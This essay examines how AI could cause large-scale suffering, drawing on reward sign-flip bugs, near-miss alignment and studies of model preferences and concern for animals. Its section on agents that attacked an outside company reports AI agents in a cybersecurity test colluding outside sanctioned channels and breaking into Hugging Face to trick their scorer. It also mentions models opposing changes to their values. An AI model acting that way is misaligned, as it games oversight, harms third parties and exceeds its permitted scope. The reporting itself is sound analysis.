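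He gives the example of people asking an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds abnormal brains that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. No one, including the AI, intends the suffering. But the AI makes as many of these minds as it can, whereas a paperclip maximiser would make only as many workers as it needed.

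In a more extreme example, the AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it minimises what it was built to maximise. It would fill space with intense torment. A more accurate description makes this outcome worse, because the AI knows more precisely what people want to avoid. Tomasik calls this a toy example. Error-correcting memory could fix a sign flipped by a stray cosmic ray, and independent teams could each specify the goal to catch human mistakes.

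But people do make mistakes like this. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, asked the campaign's computer staff about a suspicious email. A staff member meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

Ziegler and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), describe a sign error in an actual AI system. They were training a language model to continue a piece of text in a way that people would rate highly. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) identifies it as a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. In simplified form, they wanted the model to maximise

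r − βK,

where r is the predicted human rating, K measures how far the model has drifted from its original way of writing, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Reversing this whole score gives −r + βK, which rewards the model for drifting and would usually produce incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the penalty, so the model in effect maximised

−r − βK.

The model was now being trained to produce the continuations people would rate worst, while still writing natural language. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They suggest that a device like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker halt the production line, would have allowed any rater to stop the run.

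*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion, considers whether the same thing could happen with a far more powerful system. ("Hyperexistential" here means worse than extinction.) Some participants thought the chance was close to zero. They argued that a reversed goal leads to the worst outcome only if the system has an accurate description of human values and nearly everything else about it works. They also argued that people already know about the danger and would switch off a system that behaved so badly in training. One participant gave a chance of under one in a million that a system trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed. In that participant's experience, a system with such a mistake usually learns nothing at all.

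The person who started the discussion first estimated around 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered that by about a factor of ten after hearing these arguments. Another participant thought one in a million was reasonable because the error had already happened once at a major AI company.

The argument about training from scratch doesn't fit the OpenAI case very well. GPT-2 had learned to write before the researchers trained it on ratings, so it could produce fluent text of exactly the wrong kind. The argument about noticing is stronger. Anyone who had read the output would have known that something was wrong, and the model had no way to keep anyone from stopping it. A reversed system would be dangerous only if it became powerful before anybody checked it, or learned to hide the error.

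Even a tiny chance of reversing an AI's concern for suffering matters, because suffering could increase so much. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that is concerned about suffering could prevent at most that millionth, whereas an AI with the concern reversed would produce the full amount. If the chance of reversal is above one in a million, adding the concern does more harm than good in expectation. Some guesses in the online discussion are above one in a million and others are below it. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and he suspects that wider concern for suffering among researchers does more good than harm. He is less sure about writing that concern explicitly into an AI's goal.

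The safest goal depends on which error is more likely. If the goal might be reversed, one that counted only happiness would be safer than one that also counted suffering, because reversing it would produce a world without happiness rather than one of torment. If the more likely error is a mistaken idea of a happy mind, a goal of minimising suffering would be safer, because the AI wouldn't try to fill space with minds.

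### The middle of the curve

Tomasik draws the risk of a near miss as a curve that peaks somewhere between no work on alignment and perfect alignment. The risk is about zero with no alignment work, where the AI has an alien goal, and zero with perfect alignment.

In a toy model, helping to align AI can raise or lower the risk, depending on how close the AI's goal already is to human values. Let x be that closeness, from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI has a chance x of filling space with humanlike minds and a chance 1 − x of getting something important about them wrong. The risk of a near miss is then x(1 − x). Raising x from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the risk from 16% to 25%, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces it to 9%. Nobody knows the shape of the real curve, or which side of the peak current work is on.

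The curve also leaves out every other kind of suffering, so it can't show that alien goals are safer overall. Tomasik says it is not obvious that near misses pose more total risk than either paperclip maximisers or well-aligned systems. The AI that builds depressed minds may understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive. A paperclip maximiser would simulate such agonies if the results were useful. A near miss might also distort the idea of sentience so badly that the AI creates far fewer sentient beings than a well-aligned one would.

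Near misses also happen without AI. Some Buddhists practise "mercy release", in which they free captive animals out of compassion. This has become a business in which hunters trap birds, sell them to people who want to release them, and then wait to catch them again. Hunters would not trap birds for this purpose if nobody cared about animals. Still, Tomasik presumes that concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes in the world today, which is a reason not to reject a value just because somebody could apply it badly.

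He recommends that people worried about near misses research ways to avoid them, including designs that keep an AI's goal far from the worst outcomes, rather than do more or less alignment work in general. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide similarly suggests that avoiding the worst cases may be easier than fully solving alignment.

### Serving the wrong people, or the right people badly

"Alignment" can mean that an AI shares humanity's values, or only that it does what its operators want. The second meaning is closer to what companies sell. A system that carries out its users' tasks perfectly may make those users more capable without changing how they treat animals or digital minds.

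*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, from July 2026, separates human misuse of AI, such as governments using it for surveillance, repression and punishment, from two kinds of uncontrolled AI, one misaligned and one aligned with flawed values. It describes the second kind of uncontrolled AI as overlooked and warns that an AI aligned with society's present values could preserve society's moral blind spots and even lock them in. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* adds that AI could increase suffering by strengthening harmful institutions and concentrating power.

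Cruel or vengeful people would be the most direct danger. Tomasik points out that many Christians and Muslims have believed for centuries that a perfectly good God tortures unbelievers forever, and he considers what might happen if such views became more popular among the world's elites. He has also seen progressives online take pleasure in their political opponents' misfortunes. But he doubts that most humans will want to create as much suffering as possible any time soon, because people's brains are so alike and their basic instincts, which an AI with a reversed goal would lack, rule out the very worst changes in values.

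The number of cruel people matters less than the rules that apply to them. Suppose one person in ten thousand would torture simulated minds for pleasure if nobody could interfere. If an AI gave everyone alive an equal share of the universe with no rules about its use, about 800,000 people would do so. If it gave everything to one person chosen at random, the chance that a torturer would run the universe would be one in ten thousand. The expected share of resources controlled by cruel people is the same either way, but rulers don't come to power at random, and cruel people may be more willing than others to do what gaining power requires. A ban on torture would remove the danger under equal shares if the AI enforced it, but a single ruler could decide whether to have a ban at all.

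Carelessness is probably more common than cruelty. People might seed other planets with life because they find nature beautiful, and most of the animals that evolved there could die painfully soon after birth. Tomasik thinks real planets may be a minor part of this problem, because the estimates he cites suggest that making a planet habitable takes thousands of years, and he expects digital minds to arrive well before that. Simulated nature could run on any computer. People might also want simulated pets, or simulated minds for research. If AI systems can suffer, even the training that makes them obedient could unintentionally harm them.

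80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues that atrocities were so common in past societies that it would be suspicious if they had ended thirty years ago, especially since those societies often failed to recognize them. The same moral errors would do more damage if people had more power. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point to opposing trends, such as declining violence and growing concern for outsiders. Both can be true. Somebody in 1921 who expected moral progress over the next century would have been right about a good deal, but badly wrong to conclude that people would cause less suffering overall, because factory farming was still to come.

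### Which suffering goes with which system?

The three kinds of AI tend to cause suffering in different ways. The table compares them by mechanism, and its entries are inferences from arguments in this and earlier sections.

| Source of suffering | Aligned with human values | Nearly aligned | Unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Unlikely if people recognise them as minds; likely for simple or unfamiliar ones | Depends on the error | Likely wherever suffering workers use fewer resources |
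| Simulations for research | Possible, probably with limits on the worst cases | Possible, with limits that may protect the wrong beings | Likely if they are useful, with no limits on severity |
| Wildlife, pets and entertainment | Most likely here, because people enjoy them | Likely | Unlikely |
| Minds meant to be happy | Small risk | Most likely here | Very unlikely |
| Deliberate torment | Possible if the AI serves cruel or vengeful people | Very unlikely, but extreme if the sign is wrong | Unlikely except as a threat |
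| Being a target of threats to cause suffering | Likely, because it cares | Likely if its concern for suffering survives the error | Unlikely |

Alignment helps most with familiar minds that plainly suffer and less with unfamiliar ones, and it adds sources of suffering that depend on people's tastes, enemies and ideas of a happy life. An aligned system is also much easier to correct than an unaligned one. If people came to care about digital workers, an aligned system would start to spare them, provided nobody had locked in the earlier values. A paperclip maximiser would learn that people had changed their minds but would not change its behaviour.

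### What people have estimated

The following numbers are personal judgements, not measurements or the output of tested models. Nobody has a track record of forecasting anything similar.

The best-known estimate is Tomasik's, which gives a roughly 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. He bases it on the arguments about rescue missions, wildlife, simulations and subroutines rather than on a formula.

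Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether human survival is good overall, counting happiness as well as suffering. They first imagine that humanity spreads into space much as it is now. In their model, the result depends on how much animals count. The expected value is positive if a being's weight is proportional to its number of neurons, but negative if it is proportional to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human by the first method and a thousandth by the second, so large populations of small wild animals can outweigh happy people.

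They put more trust in the argument about parallel and antiparallel preferences. They think future agents will probably make more minds designed for happiness than for misery, and that this could outweigh the suffering of sentient tools. They conclude that space colonisation by humans or their descendants has negative expected value only on views that give relatively strong priority to preventing bad things.

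Critics with suffering-focused views reject that conclusion. They deny that happy minds can make up for minds in agony, even if there are more of the happy ones. They also doubt that reflection would make people much less inclined to create suffering, because the civilisations that spread will tend to be those that favour more life. In a rough estimate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that humanity would relieve more suffering in space than it caused. They assumed that future agents would spend forty times as many resources on aims we would endorse as on the opposite aims. The critics think this ratio should be ten to one at most, which would reverse the estimate's conclusion.

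Another objection is that good futures may be harder to make than bad ones. If a good life needs many ingredients, such as freedom, friendship and knowledge, an AI that misses a few may create little of value, while pain is bad without any such combination. This weakens the case for optimism about nearly aligned systems in particular, though less so for people who think happiness is all that matters.

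Both sides give little weight to a common argument for survival, that our descendants could decide later, with more knowledge, whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth little because people wise enough to hold back would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, while the indifferent or malicious agents who would do the most harm wouldn't hold back. In a model where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option adds only 0.07. The critics still don't recommend trying to cause extinction, because they think it would violate cooperation with people who hold other values, discredit the cause of reducing suffering and perhaps make other catastrophes more likely.

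If humans don't settle our region of the universe, aliens might. Tomasik works through this possibility with made-up units. Suppose humans would cause 0.5 units of suffering if they kept control, and aliens would cause 1. Let P be the probability that aliens come if humans don't, and Q the probability that humans lose control of their own expansion, for example to a rogue AI that also causes 1 unit. Expansion from Earth then causes an expected

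Q + 0.5 × (1 − Q)

units, and leaving the region to aliens causes P. With Q at 50%, expansion from Earth causes 0.75 units, so it is the better option only if P is above 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident about aliens, and he thinks 50% may be too low for Q. At 80%, P would have to be above 90%.

He then allows a rogue AI to cause some other amount of suffering, R, and assumes that aliens are as likely to lose control as humans are. With Q at 50%, expansion from Earth is better only if

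P > (R + 0.5) / (R + 1).

Even if a rogue AI caused no suffering, P would have to be above 50%. If it caused 4 units, P would have to be above 90%. The calculation assumes that humans would be kinder than aliens, which Tomasik considers plausible but uncertain. Humans would also be more likely to simulate minds like their own, which may be the minds most able to suffer in ways we recognise.

For alignment, it is more useful to compare the two outcomes of expansion from Earth, which are expansion by a rogue AI and expansion by humans in control of their AI. Expected suffering is R × Q + 0.5 × (1 − Q), where Q is the probability that the AI is rogue, R is the suffering it would cause, and 0.5 is the suffering humans in control would cause. Work that makes it easier to keep control of AI lowers Q. If R is 1, lowering Q by ten percentage points prevents 0.05 units of suffering. If R is 0.2, the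 same reduction adds 0.03 units. In this model, alignment reduces suffering only if a rogue AI would cause more of it than humans in control of their AI would.

Tomasik's 2014 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk left that question open. Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik puts a 52% probability on human-controlled AI causing less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AI, and that no clear consensus has emerged. Some critics of Brauner and Grosse-Holz lean very tentatively the other way. Tomasik's 52% is compatible with the 70%, because someone can expect human expansion to increase suffering and still think a rogue AI would probably be slightly worse.

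The figure also covers human control in general, including control by people who care nothing for digital minds. The 0.5 units in the model are not fixed. With Q at 50%, halving them would prevent 0.125 units, more than twice as much as lowering Q by ten points would when R is 1. The units are invented, but the comparison gives people who worry about suffering a reason to care about which values an AI is given, not only about whether humans can control it.

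## What do present AI systems show?

No present AI system settles planets or runs a workforce of digital minds, so nobody can directly test whether a powerful system that disregards other value systems would cause suffering on a vast scale. The assumptions behind this claim are that an AI would have fairly consistent goals and act on them, that those goals would leave out the welfare of some beings, and that the AI would sacrifice that welfare to achieve its goals. Researchers can test some of these assumptions, mostly on language models.

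### Consistent choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a stable ranking of outcomes in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model to choose between two of them. They then fitted a score to each outcome. The score varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, with mean μ and variance σ², and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

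Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means one point apart and variances of 1, the model should choose the higher one about 76% of the time.

Such scores described larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of random triples of outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

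GPT-4o's choices implied that it weighted one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models showed less preference for coercive power, which is reassuring, but more opposition to having their values changed.

To work out these exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the value of N lives with the curve a × ln(N) + b. On this curve, going from one life to ten adds as much value as going from one million to ten million. A system that weighed suffering this way would give very little weight to suffering in one more galaxy. Nobody knows whether a curve fitted to a language model's choices would hold for astronomical numbers, or for a different kind of AI.

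Choosing an outcome in a questionnaire is also different from working towards it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for checking. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. There were two versions of the prompt, in which a winning entry would lead a sponsor to fund either something the model had ranked highly or something it had ranked low. A panel of AI judges compared the two entries without seeing what the sponsor would fund.

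Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since simply urging them to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They also responded to what the sponsor would fund. When it was something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model will act on its preferences elsewhere.

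Preferences seem to affect which work a model chooses. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start on the one they picked. The models chose the shorter version more often when a task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They almost always preferred questions that let them write what they tend to write when left alone. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Typically, a model preferred its favourite kind of question to its least favourite strongly enough to choose it 97% of the time.

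These preferences were stronger and more consistent in more capable models, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for stated preferences. Wang and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Yamin and colleagues (2026) that found only moderate consistency. On this evidence, language models have something like the stable ranking that a goal-directed system needs. But their preferences are mostly about which work to do, and nothing in these results resembles a paperclip maximiser's unlimited demand for one state of the world.

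### Minds that cannot complain

Animals are the best available stand-in for digital workers because they can suffer, they can't argue for their own interests, and people's concern for them is inconsistent. Tests involving animals are therefore relevant to the assumption that an AI's goals might leave out the welfare of some minds.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for the durability of buffalo-hide boots. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist, or discriminating by species, but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur in 49% of cases and for meat in only 28%, a pattern that broadly follows Western custom. More capable models were not consistently more critical. Three successive Claude Sonnet models judged 30%,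 19% and 21% of the statements morally wrong.

Many people see nothing wrong with leather boots, so a low score on this test may mean that a model has learned human values accurately. That would not reassure people who worry that an aligned AI would treat digital minds the way people treat farmed hens.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models questionnaires that psychologists had used with people. The models expressed slightly less speciesism than people did, but in direct trade-offs they more often chose to save one human over several animals. When a human and an animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference between species, and they tended to save a more capable animal over a less capable human. This may mean that they weigh cognitive capacity rather than species. An AI that did so might protect a virtual scientist while giving almost no weight to a simple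 subroutine, even if both could suffer. However, the questionnaires may have been in the models' training data, and the models may have learned which answers look good.

Measuring concern for animals in ordinary advice is harder. *Road to AnimalHarmBench* (Kaņepājs and Li, 2025) describes the first version of a benchmark in which AI judges rated ten models' answers to over 3,000 questions by whether they raised or lowered the risk of harm to animals. A reader pointed out that the judges' ratings correlated at only 0.35–0.40, and Kaņepājs acknowledged that the agreement was mediocre. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, which introduced a replacement, reports that a model could also score well on the first version by refusing to answer or by deferring to the law.

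The new version, since renamed ANIMA, scores the reasoning in each answer against up to 13 criteria. One is whether the answer mentions large-scale harm to animals when the question doesn't. In late 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.72, Grok-4-fast 0.704 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.650. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that running the 26 questions 30 times reduced the standard error for its main model to about 0.3 percentage points. Differences of this size are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the criteria are disputable. The judge marked one answer as prejudiced because it would save a wild boar before a farmed pig on ecological grounds, and a commenter did not see what was wrong with that reasoning.

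Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, a post by the makers of an animal-welfare test for AI models, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) scored best, although Opus 4.5 had scored worst. The makers attribute the improvement to a line about harm to animals in the developer's published principles. They also say that models rarely consider animals unless a user raises the subject, but score almost perfectly when shown the criteria in advance. The models evidently know how to reason about animal welfare but usually don't do so.

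### A bullfight in Seville

A model may act differently on someone's behalf from how it advises them to act. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues tested ten models as travel agents in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (July 2026). In each of 13 scenarios, an enthusiastic user asks for something, such as an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, without mentioning animals. The model chooses among six to eight options, including at least one that exploits animals and at least one that doesn't. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, and recorded 156 results for each model.

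On average, 65% of the options avoided exploiting animals, and no model avoided it more often than an agent choosing at random would. The researchers then repeated the test with one change. They told the model that it worked for a travel company that favours experiences good for people, animals and places, but did not say what to book.

| Model | Avoided exploitation, neutral company | Avoided exploitation, ethical company |
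|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.7% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | about 37% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 36% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 21% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 88–96% |

Across all ten models, the change raised the rate by 17 to 77 percentage points, with a mean of 48.

The poor results with the neutral company don't show that the models had a goal of harming animals. Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made the harmful option the best match for the user's request, so even a conscientious human agent might have booked it, and the study included no human comparison. Choosing at random is also an odd standard for an agent whose job is to find what the customer asked for.

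The test is more informative about what happens to a value that nobody mentions. Like the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the travel agents tended to sacrifice what the request left out, and they mostly stopped once the company's stated values included animals. Without such a statement, the models still avoided exploiting animals 83% of the time when users wanted to swim with dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1% of the time when they wanted a marine park in Orlando. They tended to do better where the harm to animals had received more public attention. This relationship is uncertain because there were only 13 scenarios, but it suggests that the models' unprompted concern may depend on how often people have already complained about the harm.

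That would be bad for digital minds, whose suffering might be unfamiliar to everyone. However, a single description of the company's values was enough to change most of the models' behaviour, whereas a paperclip maximiser would be harder to change.

### Similar answers from different models

If one AI leaves out a value, another might protect it, but only if the two AIs differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different language models can give very similar responses. The researchers had 25 models each respond 50 times to 100 requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the similarity between lists, with identical meanings scoring 1. Random pairs of responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered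 the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. When two different models answered the same request, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

These numbers are less striking when compared with a better baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same request will share a topic, some vocabulary and a format. They found that 20–32% of pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Human answers to the same requests would be needed to tell how much of the similarity is peculiar to machines.

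They also re-examined the metaphors about time, which Jiang and colleagues had described as forming two main clusters, one about rivers and the other about weavers. Among 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, with many rarer comparisons. To summarise such a distribution, Schaeffer and colleagues used the effective number of ideas,

exp(−Σ p ln p),

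where p is each idea's share. Three equally common ideas give an effective number of 3. The full set of responses gave 6.23, but when the researchers left out responses that listed several metaphors, the number dropped to 1.86. The models were therefore highly repetitive on this topic, though it was also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

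Similar metaphors don't imply similar values, but there is some evidence about values too. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' rankings were more alike, and they suspect this is because their training data overlaps. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2026) in which models' stated values were almost identical, and much more alike than people's, although the models' behaviour often didn't match those values. In Wang and colleagues' own experiment, the correlation between two models' rankings of question types was typically about 0.79. For occupational tasks it was only 0.5–0.6, and a few pairs of models hardly agreed at all.

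Training may contribute to the narrowing. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, matched the ratings less closely when people disagreed about which answer was better. If developers train a model towards a single idea of a good answer, less common preferences could disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause, and they mention shared data and training on other models' output as other possible causes.

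Similarity also has an advantage in reducing suffering risks, because systems with similar values would have less reason to fight or threaten each other and might cooperate more easily.

### What a little training can change

Developers often train a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. When this makes the model's answers worse on a broad range of unrelated questions, it is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for explanations in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no convincing case. They could partly predict which answers would go wrong from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. The training also changed this activity in similar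 ways for the narrow examples and the unrelated questions.

These results are more relevant to hostile systems than to indifferent ones. They suggest that developers could make a model more hostile by accident. But the misalignment is uneven, and a model that gives malicious answers may not pursue malicious goals, just as the models in Zhou and Ackerman's competition didn't work harder for the outcomes they had ranked highly.

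A little training can also make a model's answers kinder. Sentient Futures reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored lowest on the 2025 version of its test, rose from 0.555 to 0.723 after Compassion in Machine Learning added 3,000 synthetic examples to the model's training. The new score was level with GPT-4.1's.

A model that has learned compassion for animals may lose some of it in later training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested this with 67 English questions about moral reasoning under uncertainty. A version of the model later trained to be helpful scored 46.4%, while a version later trained on computer code scored 71.9%. The paper attributes the gap to damage from helpfulness training, but part of it may come from gains from coding training, which the paper also credits with improving reasoning.

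Faunalytics' post argues that compassion is a general trait, because models rank similarly on animal welfare and on a companion test about humans, aliens and digital minds. If so, teaching an AI to care about hens might also protect digital workers. However, *Helpfulness Hurts* found that the code-trained model's advantage carried over to other languages on questions about animals but not on the broader moral questions.

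### Agents that attacked an outside company

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of AI agents tried to break into practice targets. The agents were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the exercise. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into giving them a pass.

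METR's investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

The test was faulty, though, because its designers had unintentionally given impossible tasks to most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked for every task. They kept going because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anybody.

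These faults explain why the agents tried to cheat, but not why they would harm an outsider to do so. An impossible exam question gives a student a reason to look for the answers, but most students wouldn't break into an outside company's offices for the marking scheme. The agents' conduct fits the description of an uncooperative system fairly well, because their objective didn't include Hugging Face's interests, and those interests carried too little weight to stop them.

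In other respects the agents behaved unlike single-minded maximisers. Some took part in experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the group. The sacrifice was sometimes small, because some agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Still, agents that shared an objective cooperated extensively, and there was no sign that this cooperation extended to the company they attacked. A system's willingness to work with others like itself is therefore weak evidence that it would respect anyone else.

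About 700 of 1,200 agents (58%) joined, but that share is hard to interpret. Some of the 1,200 may have finished before the attack started, and METR says that the vast majority of those using the message board at its height took part. Most of the agents in the test never used the board, and nobody knows what they would have done if they had found it.

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, which they analysed by relying heavily on AI systems that often made mistakes. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models and search the training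 data to find out why agents misbehave. METR also suggests removing parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. Until someone does this, it will remain unclear whether training had rewarded the agents for similar behaviour.

### From these models to far more capable ones

The clearest trend in these studies is that more capable models have more consistent preferences. Concern for animals shows no such trend. Faunalytics' post reports that some of the smaller models scored among the best, while some highly capable ones scored poorly. If both patterns continued, future systems would have more consistent preferences but no more concern for animals. But a handful of companies made most of these models using similar methods, and different methods might produce different trends. Developers can also change a score quickly, as when Claude went from worst to best on the animal test between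 two versions.

High scores will also become harder to interpret. Models that see the criteria for the animal test can already score nearly full marks, and a more capable system might infer them. Brazilek and colleagues checked 3,120 transcripts from the travel test and found no evidence that the models had realised it was a test, so test awareness probably doesn't explain their results. But good behaviour from a system that developers can retrain or switch off is limited evidence of what it would do if they couldn't. The same applies to the agents in July, whose activity fell sharply when many of their runs ended.

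Most of these experiments also leave out the trade-off at the centre of the argument, in which a system must give up some of its own goal to prevent suffering. The travel agents gave up only a better match for the customer's request. *HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer because it tests whether AI agents will accept a loss to avoid killing animals. Even a clear result would cover only animals that everyone recognises, and losses far smaller than a share of a galaxy.

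Behavioural tests also cannot show whether painless workers would be as efficient as suffering ones, or what a machine needs in order to be conscious. The second question made the largest difference in the earlier estimate of by-product suffering, and a model's choices about parrots, bullfights or exam scores provide almost no evidence about it.

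## How could regard for other value systems be built in?

A designer who wants an AI to take other value systems into account has to decide which of three problems to solve. People call all three "pluralism," but an AI could handle one well and the others badly.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none of which is a form of another. Its best-known modern defender is Isaiah Berlin. An AI built on this view would protect knowledge, friendship and freedom from pain separately, without assuming that more of one makes up for less of another. But it might still be certain that its own list of values was correct, and disregard anyone with a different list.

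People can disagree about values even if none of them is a value pluralist. For example, one person may care only about happiness and another only about wild nature. They need an AI that can find terms both would accept.

Moral uncertainty can occur within a single mind. An AI that is 60% confident in one moral view and 40% confident in another has to decide how to act, even if everyone around it agrees.

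The working paper *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, by Barrett and Schmidt, brings two of these debates together. Theories of moral uncertainty are about what an individual ought to do when unsure about morality. Public reason liberals hold that a state may act only in ways it can justify to all reasonable people, even when those people disagree. An AI that governed a galaxy would face both its own moral uncertainty and disagreement among its subjects. It could hedge sensibly between moral views and still impose a result that half its subjects had good reason to reject.

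An uncooperative system handles disagreement badly because it gives no weight to what others value. Moral uncertainty helps only indirectly, by giving the system a reason to compromise with critics it thinks may be right. It loses that reason if it becomes sure they are wrong.

The literature on AI often conflates value pluralism with disagreement about values. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) starts from a form of value pluralism, the claim that no common scale can measure human values, but then defines pluralistic alignment as the capacity to represent conflicting value systems.

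Giving an AI several goals doesn't automatically make it pluralist. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) uses the term "commensurating function" for a formula that combines several objectives into one score. Suppose the score adds one point for each happy life and subtracts 1,000 for each miserable one. A system that maximises this score will create a miserable life whenever doing so allows more than 1,000 additional happy ones. A stricter rule would permit only changes that improve some objective without worsening any other, but it would permit very little when the objectives compete for the same resources.

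### The moral parliament

One way to act under moral uncertainty is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. Bostrom (2009) called this a kind of metaphor and did not think it was exactly correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea in more detail.

In their example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She enjoys the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% confidence in the view that only human welfare matters, 30% in a view that also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10% in a view that counts the welfare of all animals, and 20% in a flat prohibition on eating pork.

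If Kira follows the view she finds most plausible, she eats the pie, although she is 60% confident that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, because two views with a combined probability of 50% allow it. Neither method accounts for how much is at stake. On the first view, she loses only a little pleasure by eating the curry, but on the others, the wrong dish involves killing a creature that matters or breaking an absolute rule.

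She could instead multiply each view's score for a dish by her confidence in the view, then add up the results. This method, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, probably recommends the curry. But it requires a common scale for comparing an absolute prohibition with a small loss of pleasure, and philosophers disagree about whether such a scale exists.

The parliament doesn't need a common scale because the delegates can bargain. Newberry and Ord suggest giving each dish a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even ten delegates out of a hundred then have a 10% chance of getting their way, so the others have a reason to offer them something. The curry is the likely compromise because no delegate strongly objects to it.

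A lottery could still select an option that almost no delegate supports. Newberry and Ord therefore propose that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. They admit that members of a real parliament would realize this. Imaginary delegates can't, but an AI might run its delegates as separate reasoning processes, which could work out the true rule if they were capable enough. The larger parties would then have less reason to compromise.

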